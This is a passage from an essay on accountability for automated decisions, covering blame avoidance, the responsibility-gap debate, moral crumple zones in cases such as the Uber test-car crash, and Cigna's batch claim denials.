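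They leave open whether laundering has to be intentional, and think their definition may allow for accidental laundering. But two of their examples suggest that motive matters. In one, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject, so she hands the decision to a committee that she has filled with people who agree with her. In the other, a chair wants the same result and knows that any full committee would vote for it, but she hands over the decision because she believes in democratic departments. Only the first chair launders her agency. The two votes could look identical, so colleagues would need to know why a chair handed over the decision to tell whether she was laundering.

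### Blame avoidance without a schemer

The management scholars Vesa and Tienari (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and rationalized unaccountability*, put less weight on individual motives. They use "rationalized unaccountability" to mean an ideological state in which people exercise power and control through algorithms. They think AI agent programs become objects of desire because the programs promise to transform organisations. They call the ideology a populism of elites, as opposed to a populism of the masses.

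At the benefits agency, such an ideology might take the form of a shared belief that the score is objective. Buying the scoring system would then hardly seem like a choice, since nobody argues for a less objective one, and a claimant who complained about the threshold would seem to be disputing a calculation. The belief would protect whoever chose the weights and the number 70 from blame, even if they sincerely held it. This is an interpretation, and so is the essay it draws on, in which Vesa and Tienari offer premises for critical scholars to use. Finding out how many managers think this way would require interviewing them.

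The German sociologist Ulrich Beck developed the idea of "organised irresponsibility" in the 1980s to describe environmental risks, and it doesn't depend on a shared belief either. Galantino's *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era* explains it as decision-making in which people can no longer identify an agent who caused the harm and is guilty of it. Suppose ten factories each release a chemical into a river, all within the limits of their permits, and the fish die. Every factory obeyed the law, and nobody can prove whose chemical killed the fish, so a court that looks for a single culprit will not find one.

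The benefits case could work the same way. Perhaps the procurement team followed the tendering rules, the vendor's score passed the agreed tests, the payroll file had no more errors than the contract allowed, and the caseworker met her target. There could be documents to prove all of this. Thompson would still ask whether a competent manager should have expected trouble. According to *Ulrich Beck has died* (2015), Beck wanted to change institutions, including science and business, so that organised irresponsibility would become "a sort of democratic accountability". That aim is attractive, but it leaves open who should fix the payroll file.

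Beck and Hood could both be right about the same agency. A manager might inherit an arrangement that nobody designed to protect him, notice that it protects him anyway, and resist attempts to change it.

### What would show intention

Cost and convenience can explain much of this, even when managers have no wish to avoid blame. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that automation moves discretion upstream, to the people who design or buy the system. Amazon, for example, trained a CV-screening model on its own history of biased hiring, so one biased design decision replaced many individual ones. Organisations tend to choose cheap or convenient measures because other people bear most of the harm from errors. Cofone and Strandburg say this requires only incentives that differ from the public's, not bad actors.

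The best evidence of blame avoidance would be a record of a manager rejecting a cheaper and more accurate system because it would have left a named official responsible. That would rule out saving money as his motive. Choosing an opaque system would also be suspicious if a transparent one performed nearly as well and cost no more. Other useful records would include advice on who would take the blame if the scheme failed, or an order to stop counting overturned demands just as their number began to rise. An ignored warning is weaker evidence. It shows that the manager knew about the problem, but he may have carried on because the minister wanted the savings. The Robodebt investigators had internal documents, which outsiders usually don't have.

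Hood (2007), in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, argues that demands for openness can fail, or even backfire, when officials want to avoid blame. A manager who expects a journalist to read his emails may discuss the awkward parts by phone, so missing records are little evidence either way of whether he used automation to avoid blame.

Cofone and Strandburg suggest looking at the pattern of mistakes instead. Decision-makers may put too much effort into preventing the errors that people would notice and blame them for. A judge is likely to face criticism if a released defendant reoffends, but unnecessary detention is much less visible. Suppose the benefits agency tests two thresholds on 10,000 claims. At 70, it misses 20 overpayments and sends 600 false demands. At 80, it misses 60 and sends 100. By choosing 70, the manager catches 40 more overpayments but sends 500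 more false demands. He might do this because missed fraud makes headlines, but he might also want the agency to collect more money, or sincerely think missed fraud is that serious. Cofone and Strandburg therefore treat lopsided errors as a reason to make an organisation justify itself and disclose more, but not as proof of bad faith. A regulator could use this test even if the organisation kept no minutes.

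Fieldwork on officials' motives gives only limited support to the view that they use algorithms to avoid blame. Wenzelburger's conference paper, *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy*, used documents and interviews to study how Eau Claire County in Wisconsin introduced COMPAS. According to its abstract, the software attracted officials mainly because it reduced their uncertainty and let them shift blame. But the published study, Hartmann and Wenzelburger's *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* (2021), reports that shifting blame seemed much less important to the people involved. The published finding deserves more weight, although officials who wanted to shift blame might not have admitted it to an interviewer.

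For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to handle competing institutional pressures. This shows that people can use a score for their own purposes once they have it, but not why the courts adopted the scores.

### Why not blame a subordinate?

A manager who wants someone else to take the blame might prefer to keep junior caseworkers rather than replace them with software. He can discipline a caseworker in public, but few people would be satisfied if he blamed the software. Ten thousand identical software errors also look much more like a management failure than one caseworker's mistake does.

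But a caseworker can defend herself by telling an inquiry that she had eight minutes for each case and that she emailed her manager about the payroll file in April. The manager also hired and supervised her, so her mistakes reflect on him. Software keeps logs, but somebody has to know to ask for them, and the vendor may not want to embarrass a customer.

Weaver's work on indexing suggests that a manager may care less about having someone to blame than about never being seen to decide. Once pensions rose automatically, members of Congress didn't need a scapegoat for each year's increase, because they no longer had to vote on it. An automatic rule can likewise keep a manager from being seen to decide in a way that a subordinate can't, since the subordinate would have to make the decision herself.

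The manager in the benefits case bought a score and also kept a caseworker to approve each demand, so he can blame either one, depending on what goes wrong. If he had only wanted to cut costs, he could have dropped the approvals, which take up most of her day and catch few errors. But he may have kept them because his lawyers told him to, or because he believed eight minutes was enough.

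## Whether a learning system can leave nobody at fault

With enough time and access, an investigator could find people at fault in the benefits case, such as a manager who never asked how often the payroll file was wrong. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines there is nobody at fault to find, even if the managers are honest and their records are complete.

### Matthias's argument

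Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* that operators are responsible for a machine because they control it, and that an operating manual gives them this control by setting out what the machine will do. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that. But no one can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

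The argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what she did and what followed from it.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they work, in response to surroundings their makers never saw.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or control what such a machine will do in a particular case. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that a supervisor lacks.
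4. So it is unjust to hold the maker or the operator responsible for what it does in that case.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
6. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines cause.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a tower block's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the lowest possible average waiting time, but could not have predicted this wait. The mistake isn't a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

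This covers fewer systems than people tend to assume. The benefits agency's fraud score has a dozen fixed weights, which anyone with access can read and correct. A model that learns once from old cases and then stays fixed is harder to understand, but its makers can at least test the model the agency will use. Matthias's case would be strongest if the agency replaced its score with a model that retrains itself every night.

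The fourth step is the weakest. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but calls this "a different point". For a claimant it would probably be the main point, because she wants to know why the agency used an unpredictable system on her. Matthias replies that there may be no safer system to choose, and that society can't do without these machines. That is plausible for a vehicle on Mars, but less so for the benefits agency, which had caseworkers before it had a model.

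Matthias later put more emphasis on power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that a solution would require action against big technology firms such as Apple and Google, and against wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that systems that don't learn can also produce gaps.

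Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a "culpability gap", in which several people contribute to a harm and each has a good excuse. A crash involving a self-driving car might involve the driver, the carmaker, two software firms, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agency that set the standards. Together they could have avoided the crash, but none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to have an excuse will take less care, and that victims will find it harder to get compensation.

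A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their decisions to those around them. A doctor who relies on a learned diagnostic tool may be unable to tell a patient why she thinks he is ill. This can happen even when she has done nothing wrong and the diagnosis is right.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use Bovens's definition of accountability for the public accountability gap, which concerns officials. When caseworkers lose discretion, programmers and data analysts gain it. They often work for private firms and never have to face a parliamentary committee.

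Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A gap in active responsibility arises when the people who build or use a system don't recognise this duty, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. For example, a manager at a technology firm may sincerely believe that her products' effects on privacy are not her concern.

These gaps can occur separately. If the benefits manager never tested the model, he is plainly at fault, so there is no culpability gap. But the agency may still be unable to tell the claimant why the model picked her.

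*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) formally distinguishes a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from diffusion, where several people are. It counts someone as responsible only if she could have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. In many US states, for example, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if the clemency board and the governor both support it. If neither does and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, nobody is responsible by this definition, because neither could have saved him alone. A gap can therefore arise without a computer being involved. Checking whether a decision-making procedure can produce a gap or diffusion is computationally hard, even if everyone acts only once and in a fixed order.

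By this test, the original benefits case counts as diffusion of responsibility. Both the manager and the caseworker could have stopped the £2,400 demand. The claimant has too many people to blame, and each of them can blame someone else.

### Whether accountability can be impossible

Nguyen and colleagues go further than Matthias and claim that some arrangements rule out accountability as well as blame. In March 2026 they searched an academic database for papers that mention AI or algorithms alongside words like "unaccountable". They screened the 472 results down to 14, found 17 more papers through citations, and kept 15 of these 31. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from one of their earlier projects. Thirteen of the interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a "sociotechnical" one.

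From these they drew up 20 conditions that undermine accountability, in nine categories. An appendix rates how far each condition could be remedied.

| Category | What it covers | What could remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams, firms and chains of AI agents, or powerful firms escape the rules | Clear roles within an organisation, new arrangements between organisations |
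| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue or punish the AI system | Nothing, for two of its three conditions |
| Regulatory gap | The law is unclear or missing, or practitioners don't know the standards | New arrangements, but nothing where no law applies |
| Systemic ambiguity | People can't understand the system or trace an outcome to its source | Existing methods of documentation and explanation, plus new record-keeping |
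| Moral incapacity | The AI system can't feel remorse or understand punishment | Nothing |
| Temporal rationalisation | The system outpaces its overseers, or oversight decays as staff and software change | New arrangements |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame, defer to the system, treat it as a person, or hold responsibility without authority | Partly existing measures, partly new arrangements |
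| Ideological rationalisation | People present AI as inevitable or ungovernable | New arrangements |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Speed and profit come before accountability | New incentives, which those who profit will resist |

These ratings are milder than the headline claim. Only three of the 20 conditions are beyond remedy in every case, and a fourth is beyond remedy in some. Those three concern the AI system itself as the party that would have to answer, but a model's inability to feel remorse doesn't stop the agency from answering for the model. Opacity, which matters a great deal in Matthias's argument, gets the mildest rating.

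The evidence also can't show that holding someone accountable is impossible. Interviews with 27 people can show only that practitioners struggle to do it. These interviews did reveal something the 15 papers had missed, that many people who build AI don't know which standards apply to them. The search terms also favoured papers that already described a problem, and Nguyen and colleagues applied their list to only one system, the AI agent OpenClaw.

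The claim therefore has to rest on its concepts. Nguyen and colleagues write that "no effort within a persisting configuration can achieve accountability". Whether this is true depends on what counts as the configuration. If it includes the fact that nobody has the job of answering for the system, the claim is true by definition, and a minister could end the problem by giving somebody the job. The argument still supports a more modest but useful conclusion, that asking staff to be more responsible achieves little if none of them has the authority to answer for the system.

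### The case that there is no gap

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks people who believe in responsibility gaps to say when one occurs. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle she can't predict or control, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy clearly doesn't excuse her, and it wouldn't excuse someone who knew the risk was high and went ahead anyway.

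So a gap can exist only where everybody took due care, and Königs thinks nobody has explained which careful behaviour a machine's autonomy is supposed to excuse. This also deals with much of the worry about incentives to be careful, because careless people would still face blame, punishment and claims for compensation.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. But this dispute is mostly about the word "gap", since Königs says that if the word means a problem by definition, he would conclude that there are no gaps.

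Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a harder problem when they discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Society accepts that a bridge occasionally collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Engineers broadly agree on what those precautions are for bridges, but people are still arguing about them for learned models. Until they agree, a careless agency can say that it met whatever standard there was. Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands, which is the claimant's main difficulty.

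In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. In a Philosophical Disquisitions podcast interview, *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, he distinguishes attribution, accountability and answerability as three faces of responsibility. The distinction helps because an agency that can't explain an output can still owe an apology and a refund. But a claimant can't use the distinction to work out whom to write to while the practice is adapting.

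Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, go further for public bodies. They call arrangements in which responsibility dissipates "ethics sinks", and argue that these result from decisions about how to design the software and the institution around it. A democratic bureaucracy is meant to be a chain of people who answer to one another and finally to elected politicians. Software can be used within this chain without being a link in it. They therefore argue that an agency should keep clear and fair human lines of accountability, make sure staff can check that the system works, and use AI only where it doesn't weaken the agency's legitimacy or long-term stability.

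They would treat any design that lets responsibility dissipate as evidently negligent. They also warn that the belief that AI can't be made accountable can be self-fulfilling, because officials who assume that no system can produce proper records may well buy one that doesn't.

This is the best answer to Matthias for a benefits agency, because it treats his responsibility gap as something a manager chose or allowed. It has two limits. A private lender has no chain of accountability leading to an elected politician. An agency can also name an official as responsible for every outcome without giving her any power over the model, which Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility.

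Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm's decisions can be easier to examine than a person's. A manager who rejects a job applicant can lie about his reasons, or may not know them, so a court has to guess. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the training data, the outcome its designers told it to predict and the information it used. They can also run it again with one detail changed, such as the applicant's surname. This test wouldn't work on a manager, because he couldn't give an honest first reaction to the same application twice.

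Kleinberg and his colleagues attach the condition that organisations must keep the data and the records of their design choices and let investigators see them. For a model that retrains itself every night, this would mean keeping every night's version, which is inconvenient but possible.

Detection is only part of accountability. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, distinguishes being able to reconstruct a decision from having someone who can answer for it. He describes a hiring process in which the data scientist, the recruiter, the manager and the compliance officer can each explain their own part, but nobody can justify the rejection. His essay offers no data for its claim that organisations are getting better at reconstructing decisions and worse at having someone answer for them, but the distinction holds. Even if a perfect log recorded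 which version of the model picked the claimant, there might be nobody who was required to read it.

### Danaher's case for some gaps

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps should be left open. People often face choices between moral claims that they can't all satisfy. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator will fail one of them whatever she does, and may feel guilty for years. People cope by pretending that such a choice wasn't tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Passing it to a machine causes less suffering than passing it to a person, because the machine doesn't suffer from having chosen. That works only if nobody then insists on blaming a person.

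This has a humane side, and hospitals already use protocols partly so that doctors don't have to make such choices alone at a bedside. But someone still has to decide what the protocol or the machine should favour. The gap would spare the doctor, but the committee that set those priorities would still be responsible for them.

Danaher's argument also doesn't apply to most administrative errors. The £2,400 demand didn't involve a tragic choice, because the claimant owed nothing and treating her correctly would have wronged nobody. Managers could use the argument to avoid blame, so an organisation that invokes it should have to show that every available option would have wronged someone.

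### Twenty thousand errors

Suppose the agency's model makes a million decisions a year, each on whether to demand money from a claimant. Tests show that 2% of them are wrong, and to keep things simple, every error is a false demand. The agency should expect

1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 false demands.

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140, so the total will almost certainly fall between 19,500 and 20,500. The agency can therefore predict closely how many people it will wrong next year, but not who they will be. At £2,400 per person, it will demand about £48 million that nobody owes.

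Matthias anticipates this reply in another footnote, where he says that a statistical fact about lifts is no guarantee against errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He is right that nobody at the agency knew that this claimant would get a false demand, but blame doesn't usually require that kind of knowledge. A man who drops bricks from a roof onto a busy street can't say whom he will hit, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

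Unlike bricks, though, the model might do some good. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that some harms from machines are blameless, and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real issue is whether the level of risk is morally acceptable. If caseworkers would have sent 40,000 false demands on the same claims, the model's 20,000 halve the harm, but if they would have sent 10,000, the manager has doubled it to save on wages. The 20,000 errors alone don't show whether he did wrong, but he could have made the comparison, so he can be made to defend his decision to use the model.

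He also has to look at the share of demands that are false, rather than the model's overall error rate. A model that is wrong 2% of the time can send 100,000 demands of which 20,000, or one in five, are false.

The average error rate can also hide a pattern. Suppose 50,000 of the million claimants changed jobs that year, and the model gets 30% of them wrong, which makes 15,000 errors. The other 950,000 claimants account for the remaining 5,000, an error rate of about 0.5%. Any single error looks like bad luck until someone breaks down the results by group, which takes an analyst an afternoon if the agency has recorded who changed jobs. The agency can then predict that almost a third of job-changers will get a false demand. If nobody does this analysis, the comparison with Königs's engineer is fair.

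Nightly retraining makes the 2% error rate less reliable, since the model the agency tested in January is not the one it uses in June, so the agency has reason to keep testing. If staff carefully recheck a random 2,500 decisions each month, they should find about 50 errors, give or take 7. If the true rate rises to 3%, they should find about 75, which would be hard to miss. Unpredictability in single cases therefore doesn't excuse a manager who lets the overall rate drift for a year.

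An agency that expects 20,000 false demands also has a duty to prepare for them. It needs enough staff to correct all 20,000, and it can't assume that every victim will come forward. If only one in ten appeals, 18,000 false demands stand, and the agency knowingly keeps about £43 million that it isn't owed, even though it can't tell which claimants were wrongly charged.

The agency could do everything right, picking the most accurate method available, checking for patterns, retesting every month and paying for a good appeals service, and still send a claimant a false demand. Probably nobody would be to blame for it, and to that extent Matthias is right. Jiang and Naumov's definition would still make the manager responsible, since he could have prevented every false demand by switching the model off, but the definition leaves out what he knew and what would have been lost by switching it off.

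The claimant has a right to an explanation and a correction whether or not anyone is at fault. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares the people who make and use such systems to parents whose child has broken something. They may not be at fault, but they should apologise, explain and help to put it right. Goetze thinks they should replace the system if nobody can explain how it decides. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* would assign responsibility mainly to those who had control at an earlier stage and expected to benefit. In the benefits case, that would mainly be the manager and the minister, who chose the model and wanted the savings.

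The caseworker is hard to blame. If one demand in five is false, about 12 of the 61 cases in her queue are wrong, and she has eight minutes per case to find them.

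## Human reviewers who take the blame for the system

Human reviewers may be blamed for a system's decisions even when they barely control the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares operators in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operators protect the technology by absorbing the blame for its failures.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

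One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer how much cooling water there was from the level in a different tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

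Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the incident would have been minor without "human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room, the managers who cut corners on valve tests and kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and the regulators who overlooked it.

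In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the plane was by then at such an extreme angle that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again, so the correct move restarted the warning. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

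The French investigators listed training and the aircraft's feedback among the causes, while American news coverage concentrated on the crew. Elish thinks aviation rules encourage people to blame the crew. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Elish agrees that autopilots have made flying much safer, and she isn't arguing against them.

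Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. The press blamed the computer for the Therac-25 overdoses. By then, nearly two years had passed since the first overdose, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, except from patients who felt pain. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident. That makes the benefits caseworker less likely to be blamed than a pilot, since false demands come to light slowly, one appeal at a time. She is most likely to be blamed if a newspaper reports one shocking case and the agency has to explain the same day who approved it.

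### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental software, which classified objects from sensor data and braked according to rules engineers had written. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

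| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each change erases the record of her movement | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
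| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its logs showed no activity at that point. Her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a second phone.

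Uber had decided how much would depend on the safety driver's attention. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Its engineers, worried about false alarms, had made the system wait one second before emergency braking, without alerting the driver. Even then, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not just to soften one. The software wasn't designed to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although safety drivers met them routinely. In autumn 2017 the company had replaced its two-person crews with single drivers so that it could run more cars.

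Uber also had reason to know that drivers looked at their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the cabin videos. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos. They called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which tends to happen when people monitor a machine that rarely needs intervention.

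The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another county, reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. She found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out, gave no further explanation. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to Newsday (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber put her in the car alone, and the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

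The Uber crash is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than Three Mile Island, because the plant's operators couldn't see what they needed to see, whereas Vasquez only had to look up. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recommend safety science's usual assumption that operators act in good faith on the information they have, which is hard to apply to someone streaming a show. But one can blame Vasquez and still think that prosecutors let Uber off lightly. Although the company had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019) and Arizona's governor suspended its tests, it never had to defend the one-second delay or the single-driver crews at a criminal trial.

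### Why office reviewers miss errors

Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition model matched him to the wrong face. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, recounts that all three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief also blamed the officers, calling their investigation "sloppy", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The detective should have checked the match, but he did not make the decision to equip the department with that system.

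Automation bias is one reason reviewers miss errors. People who work with an automated system tend to check less for themselves, overlook problems it doesn't flag, and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Experts do this too, and training reduces the bias without removing it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate.

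Time limits would hinder review even without this bias. A caseworker who distrusts the fraud score still can't obtain and compare a claimant's payroll records in eight minutes.

Other reviewers have enough time and doubt the system's output, but lack the authority to act on their doubts. The benefits caseworker can decline one demand, but she can't correct the payroll file or stop the next sixty demands. Giving her more time doesn't address her deference to the score, and teaching her to be sceptical is pointless if she can't act on her doubts.

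### Policies that require human oversight

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stress that staff must have discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

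Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches. People override algorithms, but they are bad at choosing when. In several parts of the US, judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations don't reliably help either, because they can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. But an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

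Some regulators say that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as solely automated. A high override rate, though, is poor evidence of good review. Suppose 12 of the caseworker's 61 cases are false demands, and she rejects 10 cases at random to show that she doesn't approve everything. On average she will stop 2 false demands and 8 demands for real overpayments, and 10 false demands will still go out.

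Green also objects that these policies make bad systems look safe. An agency can praise its algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then present those same staff as the safeguard against its errors and blame them when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before they start. This would put the burden on the people who choose the system. But it would be slow, and a public vote or consultation could approve a bad system as easily as a minister could.

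His evidence mostly concerns risk scores, face matching and laboratory tasks, so it doesn't establish how well people review the output of large language models, which can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The finding about explanations gives some reason to doubt that people review such output well.

### Cigna's doctors

Reviewers at the US health insurer Cigna were doctors who, on paper, had full authority to decide claims. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that they had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor.

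The system, called PXDX, applied a fixed rule and needed no machine learning. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial, and a doctor signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna needed a doctor's signature even though the doctor added nothing to the decision.

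Cigna denied physician Nick van Terheyden's claim for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The company expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would stand without further review, whether they were right or wrong.

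Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody lost care, because the reviews came after treatment. In a PBS News Weekend interview, the reporter Maya Miller agreed that the software automatically approves claims that match the list, but her story was about the claims that don't match.

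Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it denied thousands of claims en masse "without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). A federal court in California let the case continue on 31 March 2025 (NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025). However, the judge rejected some claims as too late and found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed another plaintiff in August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month, the two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna asked for more time. They were still gathering evidence, and the court had yet to decide whether the case could proceed as a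 class action.

Elish's theory would predict that the doctors take the blame, and they took some of it. ProPublica named three of them and published how many claims each had denied. But the lawsuit is against Cigna's companies, and its main complaint is about the system they built.

In April 2026 the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury predicted that companies will employ some people as "meat shields" who answer for the machine-learning systems they supervise (quoted in Willison 2026). He mentions the people Meta hires to review automated content moderation, and lawyers penalised for submitting a language model's falsehoods to a court. Some writers call such a person an accountability sink because that person takes the blame. Davies uses the term for nearly the opposite situation, in which a decision has no identifiable owner, whereas a meat shield is an identifiable owner but the wrong one.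 Cigna's arrangement had elements of both, since a doctor had signed van Terheyden's letter, but complaining to that doctor would not have told him why the list excluded his test.

### Matching accountability to control

In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, the management scholars Grote, Parker and Crowston propose that people should be accountable only for what they can control. They define controlling a system as understanding what it is doing, being able to predict what it will do next, and being able to influence it. They think risks grow when someone is accountable without control, because that person can't prevent the harm, and when someone has control without being accountable, because that person has little reason to prevent it. Whoever controls the system can cause both problems by passing the accountability to someone who doesn't control it.

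Who should be accountable depends on the system. If users can understand and correct it, they can be accountable for its results, provided they have enough time and their employer doesn't punish them for overriding it. If it is too complex for users but its developers can test and restrict it, the developers should be accountable. If even the developers can't predict it, they should limit it to conditions they have tested, and senior managers who push them beyond what they can control should answer for the outcome. The benefits agency's caseworker doesn't belong in the first group because nobody shows her the score's weights, although there are only a dozen.

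Grote and colleagues leave testing this theory to future research. It also relies heavily on negotiation between developers, users and managers, who are supposed to realise that sharing control and accountability benefits everyone. Grote and colleagues describe a project in which researchers and a public health agency chose a Covid-19 contact-tracing model that everyone could understand over slightly more accurate ones. Uber's safety drivers were in a much weaker position to negotiate. The company switched to single-driver crews as an operational decision, which gave it more test cars.

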